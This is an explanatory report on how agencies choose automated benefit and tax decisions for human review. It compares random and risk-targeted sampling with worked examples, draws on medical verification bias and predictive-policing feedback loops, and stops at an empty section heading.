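# Random and risk-targeted selection of automated government decisions for human review

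## Automated decisions, human review and two ways of choosing cases

Tax and welfare agencies decide far more cases each year than their staff could read. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions alone pays more than 23 million people, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. In many agencies, computers now make a large share of the decisions. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called the practice indispensable for public bodies but warned of large risks. An automated decision is a grant, refusal, change or recovery that a computer system produces, or drafts for release, without a person judging the case.

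Some of these decisions are wrong. The usual safeguard is human review, in which an official checks a decision against the law and the evidence. Staff can't check every decision, so agencies have to choose which cases to review. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reviewed 13,043 claims, about one in every 2,000 in payment, for its latest yearly estimate of fraud and error (*Background Information and Methodology Note*, 2026). In random review, an agency selects cases by chance. In targeted review, it uses a risk model, a statistical model that scores each case for its chance of containing an error, and reviews only the cases with high scores. Two of the best-known examples of targeting are Dutch. The tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of inaccuracy (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic machines*, 2021), and a system called SyRI linked data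 from several agencies to pick out people for fraud investigation.

### One claim, from application to payment

A parent in the Netherlands who applies for childcare benefit supplies the household's estimated income, details of work or study, the type of care, and its hours and hourly rate. Software applies the statutory rules to this information to work out whether the parent qualifies and for how much. The agency pays advances during the year, then recalculates from the final income and childcare data and settles the difference, according to *Calculate childcare allowance*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the public catalogue where Dutch agencies describe their software. A wrong figure in January can leave the parent owing the agency money the following year.

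An official becomes involved if data are missing, a technical error stops the calculation, or the agency has selected the case for supervision. The agency has little choice in the first two situations, because the software cannot finish, but in supervision the agency chooses to check a decision that the software could have released by itself.

*Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), a legal opinion by the Dutch state's law firm, Pels Rijcken, gives the clearest account of how that choice works. The tax and benefits agencies check returns and applications against a large set of selection rules. These select, for example, deductions that look high for the person's income, a first-year deduction for the costs of a home, corrections in earlier years, and a post office box for an address. The rules often select more cases than staff can handle, so a further selection follows. At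 the tax agency, a computer makes that selection too, taking into account the backlog and the available staff. So whether an official sees a file can depend on how busy the office is as well as on how risky the file looks.

Once a claim is selected for one of the British reviews, officials gather what different government systems hold on the claimant and look for mismatches. They also check whether staff worked out the award correctly from the circumstances the claimant had reported. They then interview the claimant, usually by telephone, and compare the answers with the file. After the review, the award may stay the same, change or stop. These reviews cover claims already being paid, whether a computer or an official decided them, but the sampling problem is the same.

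Agencies may review a case before or after payment. Dutch tax officials check a selected return before the agency issues the assessment. The Dutch Legal Aid Board automatically grants applications from lawyers and mediators in a trust-based scheme and checks a random sample afterwards, according to the Algorithm Register's *Sampler*. Checking before payment prevents wrong payments but delays correct ones. If the check comes later, people get the money quickly, but some must pay it back.

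### Deciding is not selecting

Two systems have processed the parent's claim. One calculates what the parent is owed, and the other determines whether an official should review the claim. People who work with these systems have trouble telling them apart. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) held group interviews with eleven Dutch public agencies for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, and some were unsure where automated selection ended and automated decision-making began. In the accompanying survey, 22% of the fifty agencies that answered used automated risk selection and 10% did not know whether they did.

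Either system can go wrong on its own. The deciding system may use an outdated income and set the wrong amount. The selecting system may pick a correct claim, which takes up the claimant's time and adds paperwork but need not change the payment, or it may miss an incorrect claim, so that the wrong amount is paid. Unfair selection and calculation mistakes therefore need separate fixes. One selecting system is a machine learning model that Britain has used since May 2022 to score requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and refer the high-risk ones to a caseworker.

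The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens makes the same distinction in law, treating selection and assessment as two decisions with separate consequences. In its account of income tax, returns that no selection rule catches go through a "green lane" to an automatic assessment. The computer works out the amount from the figures in the return and facts the tax agency already holds, so the risk profile does not affect it. The authority adds that an agency that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk.

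Several legal scholars dispute how much weight the authority puts on this separation. European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The authority thinks that selection for an ordinary check does not normally have such effects, though selection year after year might. Drouen and colleagues summarise the scholars' objections, including Çapkurt's argument that if an investigation happens only because an algorithm selected someone, the selection may already be a decision in the legal sense. The main disagreement is over whether being selected is itself a significant effect, but the two systems differ whichever view is right.

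### Drawing cases by lot or by risk

Uniform random selection gives every case the same chance of being chosen. The Department for Work and Pensions uses it for most of the benefits it measures, and drew 3,998 Universal Credit claims this way in its latest round.

Stratified random selection divides the cases into groups, called strata, and then selects cases at random within each group, often at different rates. An agency might do this to get enough cases from a small but important group. Suppose it has 9,000 small claims and 1,000 large ones, and it reviews 90 of the small and 100 of the large. Reviewers find 9 errors among the small claims and 20 among the large. That makes 29 errors in 190 reviews, or about 15%, which is too high because large claims have a higher error rate and are over-represented. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by counting each reviewed case as many times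 as the number of cases it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of selection. Each small claim had a 1 in 100 chance, so it counts 100 times, and each large claim had a 1 in 10 chance, so it counts 10 times. This gives 900 + 200 = 1,100 errors in 10,000 claims, or 11%.

Risk-targeted selection chooses cases by estimated risk instead of at random. The model scores every case, the agency sets a threshold, and officials review the flagged cases, those that reach it. Hand-written rules like the Dutch tax examples can also flag cases without a statistical model. Limited staffing encourages agencies to target by risk. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed inspection systems in many fields and found that public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk, because regulators cannot inspect everyone.

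Random review gives every case a known chance of selection above zero, while purely targeted review never selects cases below the threshold. The chances in random review need not be equal. The Legal Aid Board's sampler is more likely to select cases with high fees and always includes those above €3,500, but this still counts as random review as long as the board can work out each case's chance of selection.

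In practice, officials can drop cases after a random draw. Another entry in the Algorithm Register describes a Dutch random sample of small and medium-sized businesses in which an employee makes the final decision on whether the examination of the books can go ahead. In its latest round, the British department set aside 2,315 of the cases it drew, more than half of them because it or a local authority had recently acted on the claim or planned to. It replaced most of the 2,315 from a reserve list. The sample therefore slightly underrepresents claims that other officials are already looking at, which may include some picked by a targeted programme.

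### Counting the errors

We can define the remaining terms with an invented example. An agency issues 10,000 automated decisions. Its risk model flags 1,000 of them, and officials review exactly those. We assume for now that reviewers are always right.

| | Wrong decision | Right decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged, not reviewed | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
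| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong: 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.
- The hit rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer records an error: 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.
- A missed error is a wrong decision that the model did not flag, so that nobody reviewed it. There are 300.
- The detection share is the share of all wrong decisions that the reviews find: 200 out of 500, or 40%.

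If the agency had chosen its 1,000 cases at random, it could have expected to find about 50 errors, a hit rate of 5% and a detection share of 10%. Targeting finds four times as many in this example. But a review can have a high hit rate and still miss most errors. If the agency raises its threshold, flags only 200 cases and finds 100 errors among them, the hit rate rises to 50% while the detection share falls to 20%.

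Hit rates from different programmes are also hard to compare. In 2024-25 the British department's Targeted Case Review of Universal Credit found 20% of reviewed claims incorrect, a lower rate than the 24% in the random sample behind its official statistics. The department told the National Audit Office that the two exercises have different aims and methods: the random sample counts any error above 10p, whereas the targeted programme looks for larger ones.

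Reviewers are not always right, and what they record depends on the standard of proof. In the department's statistical reviews, a suspicion of intent is enough to classify an overpayment as fraud, without the proof a criminal court would require. Reviewers can also record fraud when a claimant stops responding after the first contact, even though some of these claimants may have been entitled to everything they were paid.

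### Errors for and against the claimant

The table does not separate wrong decisions by whom they hurt. An overpayment favours the claimant, at least until the agency asks for the money back, while an underpayment or a wrongful refusal harms the claimant. Wrong decisions also differ by cause, which the British statistics divide into fraud, claimant error (a mistake with no sign of intent) and official error (a mistake, delay or failure to act by the government).

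Agencies have a financial reason to look harder for overpayments than for underpayments, and their figures can reflect this. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports £9.9 billion in overpayments for the year to spring 2026 and £1.2 billion in underpayments through official error, a ratio of about eight to one. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) notes that the department separately publishes a further £3.7 billion, called "unfulfilled eligibility", which went unpaid because claimants made mistakes to their own disadvantage. Including this sum lowers the ratio to about two to one.

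Even the combined figure leaves people out, because random review covers only the cases on the list from which the agency draws its sample. The department samples claims in payment, so an applicant it wrongly refused has no chance of being selected.

Other designs cover errors in both directions. The Legal Aid Board checks its sample for subsidies that are too low as well as too high. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that automated systems should also detect signs that a citizen has made a mistake to their own disadvantage.

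### Four purposes of review

Agencies review decisions to correct errors, measure how many decisions are wrong, supply training data for a risk model, and deter false claims. A way of choosing cases that works well for one of these purposes may work poorly for another.

Risk-targeted selection is better than random selection for correcting errors, provided the model works. In the example, it corrects 200 errors, compared with 50 under random selection. The size of the errors also matters, since an agency short of money may prefer to correct ten large overpayments rather than a hundred small ones.

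Measuring the base rate requires random selection. The 20% hit rate in the table is four times the 5% base rate, whereas a random sample of 1,000 cases would usually give an estimate within about 1.3 percentage points of it. Precision depends mainly on the number of cases drawn and much less on their share of the total, which is why the British department can estimate error rates from such a small share of its claims. The burden falls on the people reviewed, most of whom turn out to have done nothing wrong.

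The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, has used separate audit programmes for these two purposes, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes. One programme audits a stratified random sample of roughly 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax goes unreported. Another picks risky returns to recover money, and examines narrower issues.

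The random programme also supplies training data. The agency fits its main risk model to the random audits and leaves out the risk-selected ones. This guards against a problem known as selective labels, in which the true outcome is known only for the cases somebody chose to check. A model needs examples of correct and incorrect decisions from across the whole population, and a file of flagged cases does not contain them. However, random selection yields few errors to learn from when errors are rare, and in the invented example it would supply 50.

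Deterrence depends on what claimants expect. Targeting raises the chance of a check for people who fit the profile, but someone who learns the profile can try to avoid fitting it. The National Audit Office accepts that openness about these tools has to be balanced against the help it gives to fraudsters. Random selection has no profile to avoid, but at a rate of one claim in 2,000 it may do little to deter someone considering fraud. Neither method deters honest mistakes or errors by the agency's staff.

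## Which errors random and targeted reviews can reveal

We knew about the 300 missed errors in the example of 10,000 decisions only because we chose the numbers. An agency that reviews only flagged cases can count the errors its reviewers find, but it does not know whether the unreviewed cases contain very few errors or thousands.

### Two worlds with the same hit rate

Suppose an agency issues 100,000 automated decisions and has enough staff to review 2,000. Officials review the 2,000 that a risk model scores highest and find 1,200 errors, a hit rate of 60%. The other 98,000 decisions are not reviewed, and the hit rate would be the same whether 1% or 5% of them were wrong.

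| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 2,000 targeted reviews | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| Missed errors among the other 98,000 | 980 | 4,900 |
| All errors | 2,180 | 6,100 |
| Base rate | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Detection share | 55% | 20% |

The agency gets the same review results in both worlds, including a 60% hit rate that might well please a manager. The reviews found over half of all errors in world A but only a fifth in world B, and the agency cannot tell from the 2,000 reviewed files which world it is in.

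Even if the model's risk ranking ensures that unflagged cases contain errors at a lower rate than flagged ones, the error rate among the 98,000 unflagged cases could still be anywhere between zero and 60%. The detection share could therefore be anywhere between 100% and 2%.

The cases just above the threshold provide a somewhat better argument. If reviewers find errors in only 10% of the lowest-scoring flagged cases, the error rate just below the threshold is probably close to 10% too, and it should fall as scores decrease. But the average across all unflagged cases could still be 1% or 5%. The argument also assumes that low scores mean low risk, which is what the agency wanted to find out.

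Suppose the agency instead spends its 2,000 reviews on a uniform random sample. Reviewers should find about 44 errors in world A and about 122 in world B. The 95% margin of error on a rate p from n reviews is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so the estimate is 2.2% plus or minus 0.6 percentage points in world A, and 6.1% plus or minus 1.0 in world B. These ranges are far enough apart for the agency to tell which world it is in. But it corrects only about 44 or 122 wrong decisions, when targeting would have corrected 1,200.

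The random sample gives a less precise estimate of missed errors than of errors in general. On average, 40 of its 2,000 cases come from the group that the model would have flagged, and those 40 contain about 24 errors. In world A, reviewers find 44 errors in the sample, so the estimate of missed errors is based on only about 20 cases. If the agency also knows from targeted review that the flagged group contains 1,200 errors, it can estimate the detection share at between 46% and 69% in world A, and between 17% and 23% in world B. These estimates are rough, but they are enough to show whether the model finds most of the errors or few of them.

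### Rare errors and small groups

A random sample of 2,000 decisions works well for errors that affect a few percent of decisions but badly for rare ones. If an error affects a share p of all decisions, each draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes the error at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Affected decisions out of 100,000 | Expected number in 2,000 reviews | Chance of at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
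|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 100 | 2 | 86% | about 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | about 30,000 |

The formula treats every draw as independent, but an agency doesn't draw the same case twice. For the rarest errors, it therefore needs somewhat fewer reviews than the table gives. For the last row, it needs about 26,000, which is still a quarter of all decisions.

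A single wrong decision can look like an isolated mistake, so reviewers may need to see several before they suspect a common cause. If an error affects 100 decisions, the chance that a random sample of 2,000 includes three or more of them is only about a third.

Sometimes reviewers find no errors of a certain kind. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) discussed the same situation for surgeons who had completed a series of operations without a complication and were tempted to call the risk zero. They recommended the rule of three. Under this rule, if an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p. If an agency finds no wrongful recoveries in 2,000 random reviews, the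 limit is about 0.15%, so there could still be 150 among the 100,000 decisions.

The rule of three also applies to subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, mentions using it for side effects by age and sex. Even a large sample may include few members of a subgroup. If a group makes up 1% of the agency's cases, a uniform sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of its members. Finding no errors among 20 people is compatible with an error rate of up to 14% (by the exact formula, as the rule of three is too rough for so few cases), so the agency would still know very little about how often it makes errors in this group.

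To estimate a group's error rate to within a margin d, the agency needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² reviews. For an error rate p near 5% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 456 reviews. If the group has only 1,000 members, about 310 are enough, because the sample then covers a large part of the group. A uniform sample would need some 31,000 of the 100,000 decisions to include that many members, so an agency that wants to estimate a small group's error rate should sample that group separately, at a higher rate.

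Higher review rates also help find rare but severe errors, if the agency can tell in advance where they would be. Suppose ten families wrongly receive demands to repay very large sums. Two thousand uniform random reviews have an 18% chance of including at least one of them. But if the agency issued only 500 demands of that size, it could review them all with a quarter of those reviews and find all ten. The agency can do this because the file shows the size of the demand. It couldn't do the same for refusals that left people unable to pay the rent, since it may have no record of how a refusal affected someone.

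### Faulty rules, underpayments and people who gave up

A risk model's scores depend on the kinds of error it learned to predict, so two decisions with errors of the same size can have very different chances of being selected for targeted review.

Errors in the deciding software itself are often the hardest to target. Suppose that 1,500 of the 4,900 missed errors in world B have one cause: after an update, the software counts holiday pay twice for people with a single steady job. Past errors mostly involved irregular incomes and changing households, so the model gives people with steady jobs low scores, and none of the 1,500 reaches the threshold for targeted review. Random review should find about 30 of them. An official who sees the same mistake 30 times can trace it to the update, and the agency can then recalculate all 1,500 decisions. The count of 122 corrected cases therefore understates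 what random review can achieve when errors share a cause.

UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, discovered that it had used the wrong first day of illness in some sickness benefit cases in which a pregnancy-related illness directly followed an earlier illness. The mistake could make the benefit too high or too low. UWV has checked for it periodically since late April 2025, and in 2026 it was planning to review 946 earlier files that might contain it. Because the agency made the mistake, a risk score based on claimants' conduct would probably not have selected these files.

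Random selection helps reveal such faults only if reviewers work out the correct decision themselves from the law and the evidence. If they rerun the same software or follow the same mistaken instruction, they will confirm the error however the agency selected the case.

Models can also miss underpayments because many agencies build them to find overpayments. These agencies label a case as an error in the training data only if a reviewer found that the claimant had received too much. If a parent receives too little because they forgot to report extra hours of childcare, the case is labelled correct, so the model has no examples of underpayments to learn from. If 2,000 of the 6,100 errors in world B are underpayments, a random sample should contain about 40 of them. But reviewers have to look for them, and an official told to check only for undeclared income may pass an underpaid claimant's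 file as correct.

Whether a review can find wrongful refusals depends mainly on the list from which the agency draws its sample. If 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions are refusals, a uniform sample of 2,000 contains about 400 of them. A sample of claims in payment, like the British department's, contains none. The reviewer may also need to contact the applicant, because the file alone won't show whether someone refused for not sending a document was entitled.

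People who gave up before a decision are on neither list, because the agency had no decision to review. They may have found the form too long, or misread a letter and concluded that they did not qualify. To find them, the agency would need other records, such as unfinished online applications or tax data on people who appear to qualify but don't claim. Both the 2.2% in world A and the 6.1% in world B exclude this group.

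Software that screens every case can still miss errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates such a system for SNAP, the main food benefit in the United States. It compares ordinary risk-based review, in which staff search high-risk cases for problems that may not exist, with a design in which AI screens all cases and points staff to a specific problem. The second design could save reviewers' time and find errors in low-risk cases. But the simulation assumes that the AI can flag only errors visible in what the applicant reported, such as data entry mistakes, so it would miss an undeclared second job. The simulation also assumes that 80% of flags in each category are correct, so this figure doesn't show how accurate a real system would be. An agency using such a system would still need to check a random sample of the files in which the AI found nothing.

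### A random draw within the flagged group

Some programmes combine random and risk-based selection, which makes them hard to classify. The Sociale Verzekeringsbank (SVB), the Dutch agency that pays state pensions and child benefit, has used risk profiles to select people for investigation since 2017, according to its Algorithm Register entry, *Prevention & enforcement*. The profiles are rule-based decision trees that may use, for example, the number of people registered at an address or whether someone has a partner abroad. If a profile yields a small group of people, staff draw a random sample from it and investigate whether each sampled person's situation matches the agency's data.

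This is targeted review, even though its last step is random, because people outside the profile have no chance of selection.

Suppose our agency can review only 500 of its 2,000 flagged cases and picks them at random. Reviewers should find about 300 errors, a hit rate of 60%, plus or minus 4 points. Each reviewed case represents four flagged cases, so the agency can estimate that the flagged group contains 1,200 errors. It would get the same result in world A and world B. The agency can't use inverse probability weighting to extend the estimate to the unflagged cases, because they have no chance of being reviewed and their weight would be one divided by zero.

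The random draw still prevents staff from picking people they distrust, and it means the hit rate applies to the whole flagged group rather than only to the cases that looked easiest. But even a reliable hit rate is hard to judge without a base rate. A profile with a hit rate of 3% would do a little better than random selection in world A, where 2.2% of all decisions are wrong, but worse in world B, where 6.1% are wrong.

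The entry lists people whom the agency may leave out of a profile, including those it investigated recently and nursing home residents, whose addresses are certain. Sparing people repeated investigations is a good reason to exclude them, but the exclusion also leaves the agency with no new evidence about them.

An agency can add new profiles when it learns of new risks, but it won't receive signals about problems that no one suspects. In an account of its enforcement work, SVB explained that it generates risk-based investigations from a register of known risks, and that it does a small study of the nature and size of a possible new risk when it receives a signal of one. In 2020 it investigated 2,085 signals that it had generated itself and another 4,644 from staff who suspected fraud in their daily casework. Nearly all of the staff signals concerned living arrangements or assets abroad.

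SVB has since returned to sampling outside its risk profiles, partly to guard against tunnel vision and prejudice. In early 2025 it began a random study of state pensions paid to unmarried people, and that September it began a random study of its income supplement for the elderly. It plans such studies for every benefit law it carries out. They can reveal errors among people whom no risk profile covers. But the pension study samples only unmarried pensioners, so it can't show whether SVB wrongly pays other people the lower rate for couples.

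### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. A screening test corresponds to the risk model, and a more definitive examination, such as a biopsy, corresponds to the human review. Doctors mostly send people for a biopsy when the screening test is positive. If researchers evaluate the test using only people who had a biopsy, their results are distorted, a problem called verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983.

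In medical testing, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. It corresponds to the detection share if reviewers check every flagged case. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and corresponds to the hit rate. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test does not flag.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, use an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal in 35 of the 60 biopsied patients without cancer, so its specificity appears to be 58%.

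The correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans should have it. If 5 of 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, then 50 of all 400 should. The scan therefore detects 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and by the same reasoning its specificity is 91%. Without the correction, the scan would appear to detect 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

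Unlike these doctors, our agency has reviewed no unflagged cases, so it has no results from such cases to scale up. If it calculated its detection share from reviewed cases alone, it would get 1,200 out of 1,200, or 100%, in both worlds.

The 60% hit rate among flagged cases is reliable if officials review all of those cases or a random selection of them, but it may not be if they choose the files that look most suspicious. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that, in medicine, a test's predictive values stay unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the definitive examination, but become biased if other information about the patient also influences that choice.

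The correction similarly assumes that, in the unflagged group, the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans resemble the other 360. But doctors may have ordered those 40 biopsies because of worrying symptoms. Cancer would then be more common among the 40, and the correction would overstate how many cancers the scan misses. Agencies have the same problem when they check unflagged cases after a tip-off, and they can avoid it by selecting unflagged cases at random.

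Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

Even a correct method needs enough missed cases to give a stable estimate. In the example, Cronin and Vickers vary the number of cancers found among the 40 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% with five cancers, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. They calculate that one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

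Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, tested an algorithm that searches hospital records for signs that breast cancer has returned. The researchers read the charts of all 3,336 patients, so they knew which recurrences the algorithm had missed. They then repeatedly simulated a smaller review that covered every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest.

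For recurrence within three years, the algorithm's true sensitivity was 63%. Estimates from random samples of 125 unflagged patients averaged 66%, but 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%. For recurrence within five years, the true sensitivity was 68%, and 95% of estimates from samples of 175 patients fell between 56% and 85%. Random sampling was nearly right on average, but any one sample of this size could be well off. In separate simulations with invented patients, using only the checked records and ignoring how they were chosen overstated sensitivity by an average of 13 percentage points.

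Tang and colleagues also suggest how to choose the sample size before the review starts. They use the algorithm's predicted probabilities to estimate how many missed cases there will be, then pick the smallest sample that should give the desired precision. If the algorithm underestimates the risk among unflagged cases, the plan may call for too few reviews. An agency could reduce this risk by starting with a small random sample and using the results to revise the plan.

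The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial shows that offering everyone the definitive examination can reveal cases that routine tests miss. As *Getting It Right* recounts, the trial enrolled nearly 19,000 men aged 55 or over with low results on the PSA blood test, and offered all of them a biopsy after seven years. In the placebo group, 24.4% had prostate cancer. More than half of those men had had normal blood tests and physical examinations throughout, so few of them would have had a biopsy under ordinary practice.

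The blood test gave some indication of risk. *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging* cites figures for men below the usual threshold of 4 nanograms per millilitre, with cancer present in 6.6% of those with the lowest levels and 26.9% of those just under the threshold. A score can rank people in roughly the right order and still leave many cases below the threshold. Many prostate cancers also grow slowly or not at all, so counting every missed cancer overstates the harm. An agency would likewise overstate the harm from missed errors if it counted those of a few cents.

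### Checking only the flagged records

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, November 2026) examined the problem in records labelled by AI. A language model read 35,618 American job postings from LinkedIn and flagged those it judged fully remote. Researchers usually check such labels by reading a sample of the flagged records. By that test the model did very well, as about 95% of its flags were correct according to the text of the posting.

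Employers had marked 4,787 of the jobs as remote in a separate field, but the model had not flagged 2,637 of them (55%). It tended to flag short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. The long postings were often for better-paid jobs, so the missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable jobs that the model had flagged.

This distorted the pay comparison the labels were meant for. With the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than others (0.086 on Farahat's logarithmic scale). After correction, the gap was about 15% (0.14). To find the cause, Farahat corrected each kind of error in turn, treating the employers' field as correct. Correcting the jobs wrongly flagged as remote hardly changed the result, while correcting the remote jobs the model had missed brought it almost exactly to the true value. About two thirds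 of the distortion came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

A benefits agency could make the same mistake if it assumed that the errors it missed resemble the ones it found. If the 1,200 errors in the flagged group average €2,000 each, the agency can't conclude that the missed ones do too. The missed errors may be smaller or mostly underpayments.

The 55% miss rate should be treated with some caution because the employers' field was not fully reliable. When Farahat had readers check the postings, 86% of the model's apparent false alarms turned out to be remote jobs that the employer had failed to mark. Among the apparent misses, only about 27% were described as remote in the text, and 51% had no text about where the work took place. Part of the miss rate therefore reflects information missing from the text, much of which was in the location field. Postings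 that listed only "United States" were nearly always remote, and adding a simple rule for them raised the share of remote jobs caught from 45% to 72%. In a benefits agency, too, missed errors may be easy to find in data that the model doesn't use.

The check covered 650 postings, drawn from both flagged and unflagged records. A person and a second AI system were to judge each one separately and settle disagreements by a written rule. The largest group was the 28,500 unflagged postings without any keyword for remote work. Readers found no remote jobs in the 336 they read from this group. By the rule of three, this puts the rate below 0.9%, which could still mean about 250 remote jobs there. Earlier in the study, when they had read fewer postings, the limit was 3.3%, or about 940 jobs.

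The readers did not see the salary or the model's label, except that the salary was initially visible for the first 200 postings. The person's judgements of those postings followed pay about three times as steeply in that first reading as in a second, blind one. Farahat calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample was small. The difference is a reason for agencies to hide risk scores from reviewers, since an official who knows that the model flagged a case may examine it more closely than a randomly selected case.

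## How a model trained on its own flagged cases can keep its bias

When officials review flagged cases, they correct some decisions and produce examples for training the next version of the risk model. Because the old model's scores determined which cases the officials saw, those scores affect what the new version can learn. This feedback loop can carry a bias from one version to the next even if every reviewer judges fairly.

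### Four premises

The argument that such a model keeps its bias has four premises:

1. The first training data are skewed. For example, past reviews may have concentrated on one group of claimants.
2. The model's scores decide which cases officials review.
3. The agency finds out whether a decision was right only if an official reviews it.
4. The agency retrains the model on the results without correcting for how it selected the cases.

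If all four conditions hold, the old skew affects which cases are reviewed next, and those reviews produce data with a similar skew. A bias can therefore last, but whether it stays level, grows or shrinks depends on how the agency turns review results into scores.

Training the first model on a random sample avoids inheriting bias from earlier case selection. But a small random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, and retraining the model on the cases it flags can preserve that skew too. The model may also become inaccurate later, when the rules or claimants' circumstances change.

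A model's scores have less effect on which cases enter its training data if officials also review cases for other reasons. Random selection adds cases of every kind. Tip-offs may introduce their own bias, because they add cases that a neighbour or colleague found suspicious.

Agencies can also discover errors without a review, mainly when claimants object to a decision. Objections reveal only some of the errors in unreviewed cases, because people who received too little have more reason to object than people who received too much.

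If the agency never retrains the model, the bias does not change. If the agency retrains it and corrects for how it selected cases, it can often remove the bias, as long as it has reviewed some cases of every kind.

### Two groups with the same error rate

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out mathematically where such a loop leads. They studied software that sends police to neighbourhoods based on recorded crime, but their model also fits an agency that divides its reviews between two groups of claimants.

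In a hypothetical example, groups A and B are the same size, and 10% of decisions in each are wrong. Past records contain 60 errors from group A and 40 from group B. An urn can represent these records, with 60 red balls for group A and 40 black balls for group B. For each review, the agency draws a ball, puts it back and reviews a case from the matching group. If the reviewer finds an error, the agency adds another ball of that colour.

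Both groups have an error rate of 10%, so the next review has a 60% × 10% = 6% chance of adding a red ball and a 40% × 10% = 4% chance of adding a black one. When a ball is added, it is therefore red with a probability of 60%. The expected split stays at 60 to 40 however many reviews the agency carries out, so the agency never learns that the error rates are the same.

The actual split can move away from 60 to 40. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 balls, this value has a 95% chance of lying between about 50% and 69%. With only 6 and 4, the range is 30% to 86%. With five balls of each colour, it is 21% to 79%, so a loop can create a skew from balanced data if the agency starts with few records.

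The outcome is more extreme if the agency sends every review to the group with the most recorded errors. Group A leads by 60 to 40, so it gets all the reviews from the start, and each error found there adds to its lead.

Ensign and colleagues proved that when the true rates differ, even proportional reviews eventually all go to the group with the higher rate, however small the gap. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second group's share tends towards 100%. But this can take a very long time. If the 10% group starts with the 60 balls, a rough calculation that ignores chance gives about 65,000 reviews before the two groups draw level. At 2,000 reviews a year, that is more than 30 years, during which the starting data matter more than the true rates.

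The researchers also simulated the urn with drug crime data from Oakland, California, letting old records gradually drop out. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls, and the one with the second most started with 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding more records from the places that get more attention. If one area gets 90% of patrols, the police discard 90% of the incidents that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover elsewhere. In the benefits example, 1,000 reviews would find 60 errors in group A and 40 in group B. The agency would discard 60% of the group A errors and 40% of the group B errors, which leaves 24 from each.

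Inverse probability weighting gives the same balance without discarding records. The agency divides each count by the group's share of reviews, so 60 ÷ 0.6 and 40 ÷ 0.4 both give 100. If group B's true error rate were 11%, the results would be 100 and 110, the correct ratio. Neither method helps when group A gets every review, because group B then has no new records to keep or weight.

In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the correction kept the predictions close to the right ratio, although they remained noisy. The correction changed only the program's input data, so an agency could apply it to software it had bought and could not alter.

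Crimes reported by residents also weaken the loop, because police learn of them wherever they patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives groups with rates of 10% and 11% shares of 46.4% and 53.6%, while the correct shares are 47.6% and 52.4%. This assumes that people in both groups report crime in proportion to how often it occurs, which the researchers doubt. Objections to benefit decisions could have a similar effect, but only if both groups were equally ready to object.

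### Harcourt's ratchet

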